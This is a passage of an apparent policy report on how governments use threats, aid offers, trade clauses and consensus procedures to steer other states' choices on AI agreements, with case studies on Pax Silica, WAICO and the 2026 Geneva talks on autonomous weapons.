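The court then took a narrow view of economic coercion. The United States had stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and finally imposed a full trade embargo. The judges did not regard these measures as a breach of the rule. They reasoned that a state need not continue a trade relationship longer than it wants to, unless a treaty or another specific duty requires it. But they found that the embargo violated the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce.

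Some lawyers argue that, despite the judgment, a court could rule differently when a state explicitly uses economic measures to dictate another state's sovereign decision. The demand over the shipping rules would be a good test, because the American government stated in writing which decision it wanted. No court has ruled on such a case, and a small state would need to find one with jurisdiction over the United States. A threatened state has better prospects if it can point to a specific promise that the penalty would break, such as one in a trade agreement or contract. The EU has written its own law against economic coercion, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows it to retaliate.

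### Signs that a threat is credible

Since the law gives so little protection, a government has to judge for itself whether the other side would carry out a threat. The cases above point to four things to check.

One test of a threat is whether it names a penalty. In April 2025 the United States spoke of "reciprocal measures", and 63 states approved the shipping framework regardless. By October it had threatened port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions, and said who would face them. The 2020 letter about the nuclear ban treaty named no penalty, and no state withdrew. JD Vance's warning in Paris about regulating American technology companies was equally vague about the consequences. A vague threat can still frighten a government, but the sender can easily drop it later.

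To be credible, a named penalty also needs a legal basis. The threat of aid cuts in 2003 was highly credible because Congress had made the cuts automatic unless the president acted to stop them. In the shipping case, the visa threats were easy to carry out because American immigration law lets the secretary of state refuse entry to foreigners on foreign policy grounds. The legal basis for tariffs was less certain. A federal appeals court had ruled in August 2025 that the emergency powers law behind many of President Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, although they stayed in place during the appeal. A foreign ministry that receives a threat should ask its lawyers in Washington which statute would authorise the penalty and whether anyone else would have to approve it.

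A threat is also more credible when carrying it out would do little harm to the state making it. Refusing a visa to a diplomat from a small country does the United States almost no harm. Port fees would do more, because ships under foreign flags carry most American imports and their owners would pass on part of the fee, raising the freight costs Washington was complaining about. A penalty that starts out credible may not last, as with the aid cuts, which looked nearly harmless to the United States in 2003 but harmful by 2006. A government that can manage without the aid for a few years may do better by waiting.

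The last thing to check is whether the state has carried out similar threats before. By the time the IMO met in October 2025, the United States had revoked the Colombian president's visa, sanctioned ICC judges and, that same week, begun charging port fees on Chinese ships. Each of the main shipping threats therefore had a recent precedent. According to Grist, American diplomats also pressed other countries over a planned treaty on plastic production. The shipping case itself adds less to this record than its fame suggests, because the United States had tied its penalties to the framework passing. The framework did not pass, so we don't know whether the United States would have punished the 49 states that voted to go ahead.

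## Recognising offers and demands to choose a bloc

Offers are harder to detect than threats because neither side has much reason to complain. When one government pays another for its vote, both will usually describe the money as ordinary aid. Economists have therefore looked for offers by checking whether a country receives more aid when its vote becomes useful to a donor.

### Aid to temporary members of the Security Council

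Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council rotate among member states, which serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, used this rotation to study American aid to developing countries between 1946 and 2001. They compared each country's aid during its time on the council with its aid in other years, so a country that always receives a lot of aid does not distort the result. They also allowed for regional trends and for changes in total aid.

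The estimated effect of a seat was 0.466 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to a rise of about 59 per cent in American aid (e^0.466 ≈ 1.59). The average developing country in the data received about $26 million a year at 1996 prices, so the rise was worth nearly $16 million. The estimate is imprecise and is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.

The evidence is stronger for years in which the council had important business. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many New York Times articles mentioned both the UN and the Security Council. In the quietest years, members received essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest years, their aid rose by nearly 170 per cent, or by about 110 per cent after also adjusting for income per head. Countries start campaigning for a seat years in advance and cannot know whether a war will break out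 during their term, so chance largely determines which of them serve in a busy year.

Aid to a country rose in the year it was elected to the council, peaked in its second year of service and fell back almost to its earlier level once it left. The fall counts against two innocent explanations for the link between seats and aid. A seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country might win both a seat and more aid because it is becoming more prominent. In either case, aid should stay high after the term ends.

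The study measures payments to members but not how they voted. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, points out that recorded council votes are usually unanimous, so the extra aid could be a reward for prominence rather than for votes. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2019) used voting records from 1960 to 2015 and found that American allies received more direct aid when they voted with the United States. They argue that major powers pay friendly governments openly, but use international organisations to favour governments that their own citizens distrust. Kuziemko and Werker found a similar indirect route, since UN aid to council members also rose in the busiest years, apparently through UNICEF, the UN children's fund, over which the United States has long had great influence. Anyone looking for a hidden reward should therefore check international bodies'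 loans and grants as well as a donor's own aid.

### Japanese aid and votes on whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) is better for studying votes because it has had one main dispute for decades. In 1982 its members voted to stop commercial whaling. Japan has since led the states that want to lift the ban, while the United States, Britain and France have defended it. Any country can join for a modest fee, and each member has one vote. Membership grew from 40 to 70 countries between 1991 and 2006, and the new members on Japan's side included landlocked Mali and Mongolia.

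Dippel counted a country as pro-whaling in a given year if it voted with Japan on more than 75 per cent of proposals. He tracked aid from Japan, the United States, Britain and France to 148 countries from 1982 to 2006. If a country received more aid from all four donors after joining Japan's side, the cause could be a hurricane or a new government that donors liked. If Japan was buying votes, its aid should rise while aid from the other three does not.

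He found that one year after a country joined the pro-whaling bloc, its aid from Japan had risen by about $9 per inhabitant. It rose by another $9 the following year and then stayed there. The average recipient got only about $7 per inhabitant from Japan, so the increase was large for these countries. It cost Japan little, because small Caribbean islands account for much of the result. Dominica has about 70,000 people, so $18 each comes to less than $1.3 million a year.

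Aid from the anti-whaling donors fell by around $19 per inhabitant, but this decline began before the countries changed sides. Some may have turned to Japan because their older donors were already losing interest, so the cuts may not have been punishment for their votes. Japanese aid rose only after a country had joined the bloc.

Jonathan Strand and John Tuman also studied Japanese aid and whaling votes in a 2012 article. Dippel re-ran what appears to be an earlier version of their analysis, along with another team's study, and reports that neither set of results held up when he compared each country only with itself. Both studies also looked only at Japanese aid, so they could not account for what other donors were doing. Dippel's own study is therefore the better evidence.

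It still cannot rule out other causes. A government that moves closer to Japan in general, perhaps because it wants help with its fishing industry, might vote with Japan and receive more Japanese aid without trading one for the other. Averages over dozens of countries also cannot prove a bargain with any one of them. A payment that follows a vote may reward a state for what it wanted to do anyway. Such a payment counts as an offer here only if someone declared it before the vote.

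For that, one needs testimony or documents. In 2000 Atherton Martin, a minister in Dominica, resigned after his government opposed a whale sanctuary in the South Pacific. He said that Japan had threatened to review aid projects if Dominica did not vote with it. The next year Masayuki Komatsu, a senior Japanese fisheries official, told Australian radio that Japan used aid and diplomacy to win support on whaling. The Japanese government denied buying votes. Together with Dippel's figures, these accounts make a strong case that aid and votes were connected, although Martin described a threat to aid that Dominica already expected, rather than a new reward. (Money for a government's budget is also legally different from a bribe to its delegate, which treaty law treats as corruption.)

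The evidence suggests that extra aid lasts as long as the recipient has a vote to offer. Extra aid to Security Council members ended when they lost their seats, while extra aid continued for Japan's supporters in the IWC, where votes took place every year in the period Dippel studied. A government that stays out of an AI agreement this year can join it next year, so an outside power that wants to keep that government out also has reason to pay in instalments.

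### What governments and companies offer in AI

In AI, the possible rewards include advanced chips, data centres, investment, access to models, training, defence cooperation and a place in supply chains. Recent deals of each kind rarely set a public condition about membership of another agreement.

Advanced chips are the reward that Washington controls most directly, because their export requires an American licence. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading chips. It announced security and reporting conditions, but none about international AI agreements. According to Business Standard, Humain has since launched a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, so access to American chips evidently does not rule out using Chinese software.

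Business Standard reports that Kazakhstan's government signed an investment deal in 2026 for a "data centre valley", worth up to $10 billion and involving Nvidia. The report mentions no condition about other agreements.

Direct investment can come from a state as well as a company. *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) cites a $90 million American government investment in Cassava Technologies, an African company that builds computing capacity with Nvidia technology, and reports no clause about agreements with other countries. As a condition of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024, the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. That limited G42's choice of suppliers, but not which treaties the United Arab Emirates could join.

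Companies also offer access to their models. In February 2025 OpenAI and the Estonian government announced that older secondary school pupils would receive a version of ChatGPT for education. They announced no condition about AI treaties. Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government that already has such a model on its own computers cannot lose it as punishment for signing an agreement. Access through an American or Chinese company's servers is easier to withdraw.

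China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The offer is not limited to countries that refuse American agreements. If China shared the places equally among 130 developing countries, each would receive about eight a year.

Defence cooperation is harder to assess because governments keep much of it secret. The United States and Saudi Arabia announced a strategic defence agreement and an AI partnership during the same visit in November 2025. Announcing them together gives each side something to lose in both fields, but no condition about staying out of AI agreements has become public.

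The American-backed industrial zone in the Philippines offers the country a place in supply chains. Mother Jones describes a planned 4,000-acre site north of Manila for chips, data-centre technology and logistics. The project belongs to Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, so the offer depends on taking part in that coalition. The Philippines would bear much of the expense. It promises companies up to seven years without tax, up to 20 more years at reduced rates, and 99-year leases. It also allows up to 90 per cent of a company's staff to work remotely, which would limit the number of jobs for local people.

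In diplomacy, the lack of a public condition is weaker evidence that no condition exists than it is in business. Okolo reports that the US State Department offered the drone company Zipline up to $150 million for medical deliveries in Africa, on the condition that African governments signed $400 million in contracts. A company needs to state such terms clearly, but a donor that wants a country to avoid an AI treaty can say so privately. Investigators should therefore compare which countries received the money with which later signed the treaty.

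### Pax Silica and the draft letter

In AI, Pax Silica comes closest to a reward with a stated condition about joining other agreements. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other products that AI companies need. According to Mother Jones, the first signatories were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Union and several European governments joined in June.

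Helberg has been open about the aim. According to Gizmodo, he told Politico that partners who aligned their policies could "basically block China's Belt and Road Initiative", China's programme of building ports, roads and other infrastructure abroad. Pressure to choose between the United States and China predates the coalition. In May 2025, Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* described Washington and large American companies as trying to force a choice between American and Chinese AI.

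Members of Pax Silica can take part in shared investment opportunities, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) lists further projects that Helberg announced at a summit in June 2026. The United States committed $50 million to PaxPass, a system to speed up shipments of AI goods, and created a training programme, the Foundry School, with Stanford University. It also planned an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies.

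So far these benefits are modest. In March the State Department announced a fund of $250 million, but on 3 December Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still described it as proposed. Shared equally among the 23 signatories other than the United States, it would come to about $11 million each. Members probably care more about investment by American companies and good relations with Washington, but the declaration guarantees neither. Some may also hope for a share in an American lead in AI, though the value of that share is harder to estimate.

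In August 2026, Reuters obtained an undated State Department draft addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a June declaration of shared aims with the United States. The signatories included members of Pax Silica and other countries that wanted closer AI cooperation. In the draft, American officials wrote that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" and asked governments to "choose deliberately". They did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the purpose was to make clear that countries "can't have it both ways".

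The leaked letter shows what officials were considering, but there is no public evidence that the State Department sent this demand to any foreign government. Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out or whether officials would change it first. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the letter on 15 August as still a draft, and no later report has confirmed delivery.

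In October 2026 the State Department publicly made a similar demand. It said a country "substantively engaging" in projects with a rival vision for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, could not be a trusted partner in the coalition. Business Standard reported this in an article about Pax Silica and China's rival organisation.

The change from "membership" in the draft to "substantively engaging" could matter. Membership is easy to check, while the new wording might allow a country to belong to a Chinese-led organisation without taking much part, and could exclude a country that never joined but worked closely with one. The October statement names no date, procedure or official who would decide, so Washington can treat similar countries differently, and it is hard for them to know what would satisfy it.

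A demand to stay out of the Chinese-led organisation can be a threat or an offer, depending on the recipient. It is a threat to a Pax Silica member that already expects investment, because the member would lose that investment by joining the organisation. To a country outside both groups, it is an offer of Pax Silica membership on the condition that the country stays out of the rival. It may be neither to a country that has no interest in American projects.

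Some exclusivity is defensible. An American official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining an initiative designed to advance another. If members exchange information about weaknesses in ports, chips or export controls, they have good reason to worry about where it goes. That argument is much weaker for a course on using AI in farming. The United States could restrict access to sensitive work without asking governments to leave a forum where they discuss common standards.

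Ian Bremmer, a political analyst, raised a different objection in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances* (2026). He called the supply-chain initiative good and overdue, but questioned whether governments should commit to Trump policies that might not last. A country bears the losses from leaving the other bloc immediately, while the benefits of Pax Silica depend on several years of American commitment.

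The demand also does not extend to every AI agreement. The EU belongs to Pax Silica and has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, and Britain has signed both. An EU representative told Axios that European laws were "not up for negotiation" in the EU's technology talks with Washington. Pax Silica members can therefore adopt legally binding rules on AI, at least if they are large partners and China did not initiate the rules.

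On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration, published in full by Tulsa Today, commits them to shared ideas about which technologies and infrastructure need protection. They also agreed to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five subjects for these, from AI adoption to supply-chain security. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that they discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

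The declaration supports "coordinated efforts to address economic coercion", and its signatories reaffirmed their cooperation on protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". Washington could cite that language against a partner with close Chinese ties, but the declaration does not ban signatories from joining other organisations, including Chinese-led ones. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* confirms the ten signatories. Kazakhstan was not among them, but neither were the EU and a dozen other members, so Kazakhstan's absence alone is not evidence that Washington excluded it.

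### WAICO and China's offers

China presents its organisation, WAICO, as open to all. The 29 founding members, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Business Standard reports that Kazakhstan hopes membership will give it a say in setting regional and global AI standards, which few countries outside the two leading AI powers have.

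Alongside WAICO, China promises practical help. Besides the 5,000 training places, Global Times lists cooperation centres with regional groups in Africa, Asia, the Arab world and Latin America, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The newspaper does not report that countries must join WAICO or stay out of Pax Silica to receive this help. By that account, these are benefits of cooperating with China, not offers made in return for staying out of an American agreement.

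China had built support for this approach before WAICO existed. Okolo notes that more than 140 countries co-sponsored China's UN resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024, and people from more than 40 countries attended its workshops. She argues that many governments find Chinese partnerships attractive because they offer predictable funding with fewer political conditions, even though they can create other forms of dependence. She also criticises the United States for closing development programmes while asking other countries to adopt American technology. This helps explain why a government might join a Chinese initiative without any pressure from Beijing.

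Chinese funding goes well beyond training. AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, has found Chinese government grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. According to Business Standard, major recipients include Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya. "Enable" is broad, since a network or data centre can serve many purposes. The count also does not show how much of the money was for AI itself, or whether any recipient changed a vote.

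Testing for a hidden condition would require a study of AI like Dippel's study of whaling. A researcher could compare how Chinese and American aid to the same countries changed after they joined WAICO, and check whether Chinese aid fell when a country joined Pax Silica. WAICO is only a few months old, so there are not yet enough years of data. For now, the count of 77 countries shows the extent of China's influence but does not establish vote-buying.

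There is no known public demand from China that countries stay out of Pax Silica, either. China's embassy in Washington responded to the draft letter by saying it opposed politicising trade and technology. It later said the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other". But openness also suits China's position. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Business Standard that Beijing needs to attract countries to a new coalition, while Washington already has many allies.

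China has threatened governments over agreements in fields other than AI. In April 2025 its commerce ministry publicly warned that it would take countermeasures against countries that made trade deals with the United States at China's expense, but it did not specify a penalty. In 2024 Ukraine's president accused China of helping Russia to keep countries away from a peace summit in Switzerland. China denied this.

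China also has the means to back up threats about AI. It dominates the processing of several minerals used in electronics and restricted exports during its trade dispute with the United States. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading AI models. If it adopts them, countries that depend on those models could face the same uncertainty that others now face over American chips. At present, though, there is stronger evidence of Washington making bloc demands over AI than of Beijing doing so.

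### Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Singapore

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups. It signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026, and also signed the AI Opportunity statement, according to the press release *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). Three weeks later its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. The American draft appeared in the press the following month.

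Both choices fit Kazakhstan's interests. The country borders China, which supplied a record $2.8 billion of direct investment in 2025, according to local officials. It also wants American technology and the planned data centres. Its minerals and electricity make it useful to both sides. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Business Standard that "everyone is hedging" and that her country did not want a binary choice. She also called Kazakhstan's position very precarious.

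Kazakhstan broke no published Pax Silica rule by joining WAICO. The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, and the first known draft of an exclusivity condition leaked only after Kazakhstan had signed both the declaration and the WAICO text. If the United States now asks Kazakhstan to leave WAICO, Kazakhstan can fairly call this a new condition on benefits it already expected. The United States can reply that it never promised to share sensitive projects with a member of a Chinese-led group.

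In September *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from Radio Azattyk, the Central Asian service of an American-funded broadcaster, reported that Kazakhstan was being asked to choose between the two groups. The report does not amount to a published demand from Washington to Astana. The Kazakh embassy gave Reuters no comment, and Kazakhstan has not announced that it is leaving either group. On the three tests for pressure, the demand to Kazakhstan is reported, the general American position is documented, and there is no change of position to explain.

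Kazakhstan's absence from the San Francisco Declaration could become more informative later. If the other absent members join the new working groups and Kazakhstan alone does not, it would be reasonable to suspect that it was excluded. If Kazakhstan joins while staying in WAICO, the October rule will have proved weaker than its wording suggested. A cancelled economic security zone or a delayed chip licence would also be evidence of pressure, but only if officials linked it to WAICO or if similar countries received better treatment.

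Indonesia faces a less immediate choice. It joined WAICO but is not a member of Pax Silica, so the United States has no membership to withdraw. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said the country should be able to belong to both and choose the best system. Her statement is evidence of what Indonesia wanted before any public decision about Pax Silica. If the United States later demands that Indonesia leave WAICO, and Indonesia then stays out of Pax Silica, lack of interest is unlikely to be the reason.

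Singapore has more to lose from the American condition than Indonesia does. It was among the first members of Pax Silica, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, a month after saying that it was considering WAICO membership. The American AI company Anthropic is setting up an office there. If Singapore decides not to join WAICO, that alone will not prove that it gave in to pressure, because it had only been considering membership. A record of the reasons it discussed beforehand would help distinguish pressure from an ordinary decision not to join.

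Countries can also hedge without joining both organisations. Takahiro Tsuchiya of Kyoto University of Foreign Studies told Business Standard that Japan would still use cheaper Chinese models for some lower-risk purposes. The United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco text, but its assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, described his country's aim as "strategic autonomy" in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). A government's memberships therefore do not show how much technology it buys from either side, and a government told to leave one group may still cooperate with that group's leader.

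### Trade-deal clauses on agreements with others

A trade agreement can set legal conditions on later agreements. The trade deal that the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025 requires Malaysia to consult Washington before entering a new digital trade agreement with another country that jeopardises essential American interests. Malaysia could still sign such an agreement over American objections, because the deal requires only consultation.

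Another clause penalises certain trade deals. If Malaysia makes a new free trade or preferential economic agreement that the United States considers harmful to its essential interests, and talks fail, the United States may end its own agreement with Malaysia and return to the tariff rate it announced in April 2025. That rate was 24 per cent, compared with 19 per cent under the deal. Cambodia's agreement, signed on the same day, contains a similar termination clause.

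These clauses probably do not cover WAICO or the Council of Europe's AI convention, since neither is mainly a trade agreement. They could cover a digital trade treaty with AI provisions, such as the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea. That agreement includes cooperation on AI governance, and China has applied to join. If Malaysia sought membership, Washington could request consultations and argue that China's participation threatened American interests. The text does not define those interests precisely, which gives the stronger party room to object.

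Whether this is a threat again depends on the baseline. The United States offered lower tariffs in return for a package of commitments, so Malaysia accepted the consultation duty as part of a bargain. But once Malaysian exporters rely on the lower rate, losing it would leave them worse off than before they planned around it, so an offer can become the basis for a later threat.

The penalty is less certain than it seemed when the countries signed the agreement. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's ruling against the April 2025 tariffs, so Washington cannot simply reimpose those rates under the emergency powers law. It could try to use another law, but each has its own procedures and limits. The agreement was also to take effect only after both governments confirmed in writing that they had completed their domestic procedures. Unless they exchanged those notices,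 it is doubtful that the agreement is in force.

China's commerce ministry also objected to Malaysia's deal in November 2025, expressing grave concern and urging Malaysia to consider its long-term interests. This was persuasion because China declared no penalty, although Malaysian officials would have known that China had warned of countermeasures that April.

An older clause shows that such terms can influence a government even when nobody invokes them. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since July 2020, requires a member to give three months' notice before starting free trade talks with a non-market economy, a term aimed at China. If the member concludes such a deal, the other two may leave and continue without it. In January 2026, after Trump threatened Canada with 100 per cent tariffs over an arrangement with China, Prime Minister Mark Carney said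 that Canada did not intend to seek a free trade agreement with China and cited its duty to give notice. Canada may not have wanted such an agreement anyway, but the clause gave Washington a ready-made legal argument.

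## How a text is weakened during negotiations

A government that cannot stop an agreement can still try to weaken it from inside the talks. If the talks run by consensus, it can do this without threats or payments, by demanding changes to the wording in return for not objecting. Most of the usual methods appeared at the conference on autonomous weapons held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026.

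The conference was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and regulates particular weapons through protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty that parties to the convention can decline to join. The main question in November was whether to begin negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

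### What the governments wanted

About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report published by Chronicle.lu. Fewer were ready to negotiate from a draft by the convention's expert group. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 such states, of which 66 were parties to the convention, just over half the membership. WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, reports that this number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of expert talks, after a group of African states and others joined.

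Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations before the conference. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), names these seven countries but mentions no deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the fullest account of the drafting, reports that a dozen states supported a one-year deadline and a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028. If the seven wrote the one-year proposal, others had joined them by then. Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but the wording he reports is specific enough for other delegates to challenge.

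The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, and the United States proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines instead, according to KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia had already opposed any binding measures on military AI at UN discussions in Geneva earlier that year (Arms Control Association, 2026). In 2018, the same three countries, along with Australia and South Korea, wanted to explore the possible benefits of such weapons before making new law, according to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call for a new ban treaty* (2018). The opponents' case is that a more precise weapon could kill fewer bystanders and that governments can revise guidelines faster than a treaty.

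Some European governments took positions between the two sides. KCLU lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. But France was also seeking support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that the German foreign ministry told the technology site heise online it was ready to negotiate a protocol but did not rule out another mandate that could win consensus. Such flexibility makes compromise easier, but it also gives opponents a reason to hold out for it.

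### Blocking the agenda and excluding observers

A conference normally has to adopt an agenda and rules of procedure before it can discuss anything else. Under a consensus rule, one state can refuse and delay the real subject without having to argue about it. On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda, objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations. Delegates had to carry on informally. Russia had done something similar in November 2024, when it blocked the rules of procedure for much of the first day of the convention's annual meeting, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024).

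Delay helps states that prefer the status quo. The conference had five working days, and on the Thursday Russia was still asking for changes to parts of the report unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics. Delegates settled the key sentence in the early hours of Saturday, when they had to either accept the text on the screen or leave without an agreement.

Excluding observers also limits what outsiders can find out. In an open meeting, journalists and campaigners can hear which delegation objects to which word, and a government may have to defend its objection at home. Much of the drafting in Geneva took place behind closed doors, so accounts of who objected rely on delegates' reports. This makes it harder to find a documented demand, the first test for pressure. None of the published accounts describes a threat or an offer to another delegation, and Russia needed neither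 while it could veto the text.

### Brackets

Negotiators put square brackets around words they have not yet agreed on, often with an alternative beside them. Under consensus, the brackets come off only when every state accepts the words inside. A delegation gives up almost nothing by adding brackets, but the states that want to keep the original wording must usually make a concession to have them removed.

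According to Løvold, all the operative parts of the majority's proposal were in brackets by Thursday evening. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

| When | Wording on the table | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Commits the conference to work on a treaty, which each state could later join or not |
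| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Reopens both the task and the legal form |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" | Still a treaty, but one that might contain no new bans |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | Makes a treaty the default, which states could abandon |
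| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | Removes the default but still promises some binding content |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Leaves the legal form open but still names bans as part of the content |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Settles neither the legal form nor the content |

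Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. The second objection is odd, because the convention's full title contains almost the same phrase. Delegates also told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. A negotiator who says he has no authority to compromise leaves everyone else to make the concessions, and the other delegations could not check whether the Russian claim was true.

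### What "elaborate" means

The International Court of Justice held in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969 that states with a duty to negotiate must try seriously to reach agreement, and that only repeating their own position does not meet this duty. A conference mandate is not a treaty, so a state probably could not have sued Russia for negotiating in bad faith. But the majority would still have had a standard to hold Russia to if the mandate had included the word "negotiate".

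"Elaborate" is weaker in this respect, although governments have used it to start work on treaties. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which it adopted in 2024. In 2014 the UN Human Rights Council told a working group to "elaborate" a legally binding instrument on transnational corporations, and the group has still not produced a treaty. Both mandates named a binding text as the goal, but the Geneva decision does not, so losing "protocol" probably matters more than losing "negotiate".

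The new mandate is much weaker than the majority's proposal but somewhat stronger than the one it replaces. Since 2023 the expert group's mandate had been to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. Stop Killer Robots, in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), took this to mean that the group would go on gathering ideas. The new mandate is to write the instrument itself. The previous review conference, in 2021, had also failed to start negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

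### Narrowing the scope

A treaty can remain legally binding and still require little if it covers few cases. One sentence in Thursday's draft would have had the new text mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". Codifying means writing down duties that states already have. A government that thinks existing law is sufficient could sign such a treaty without changing any of its weapons.

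Much of the narrowing happened before November. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", but also noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations. According to Head Topics' German report, the text lacked provisions on whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, reliable and traceable. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, records that some participants had already complained about this omission before the group's March session and said that states had agreed on such language earlier.

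These words matter because they could justify bans. The International Committee of the Red Cross stresses that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). If a treaty required predictability, governments would have to give up some systems. Under a general duty to obey the laws of war, each government judges its own weapons. Head Topics also reports that the September text left out AI that helps soldiers choose targets, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza. This omission removes some of the hardest practical cases, because these systems are already in use.

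### Removing legal force and extending the deadline

The November decision does not rule out a treaty. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said governments would decide in two years whether the result should be binding. That later decision will also need consensus, so the United States and Russia can still veto it. Postponing this question can also weaken the drafting. If delegates do not know whether the text will be binding, those who want a treaty have to defend every strong clause against the objection that it might become binding, and then argue over the text's legal status afterwards.

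The majority got roughly what it had asked for only on the deadline. It had proposed two years, while Washington wanted five, which would have lasted until about the next review conference. Thöni presented the shorter period as a success. But a deadline has little force under consensus, because nothing happens automatically if states miss it. The conference missed the 2026 deadline that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set for starting negotiations.

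Delay also changes how much a ban would require states to give up. An army that has not yet bought a weapon gives up little by accepting a ban on it, but it gives up more once it has trained soldiers and signed contracts. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. If he is right, even extending the talks in good faith favours the countries already building the weapons.

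### How much the United States contributed

Reports agree that the United States opposed binding rules, but they differ on how much it did to weaken the final text. Reuters attributes the weakened outcome to Russia's opposition, but also lists the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. The Associated Press reports that activists blamed both Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, but that the obstruction at the talks came largely from Russia. Løvold names both countries in his title and describes them as gradually weakening the text. He also links to a September Washington Post report on how the two weakened the earlier expert text. But in his account of the final night, every specific objection comes from Russia.

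The chair's version is more compatible with an American role. The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’* reports that Thöni said "some countries" had objected to the word "negotiate", but did not name them.

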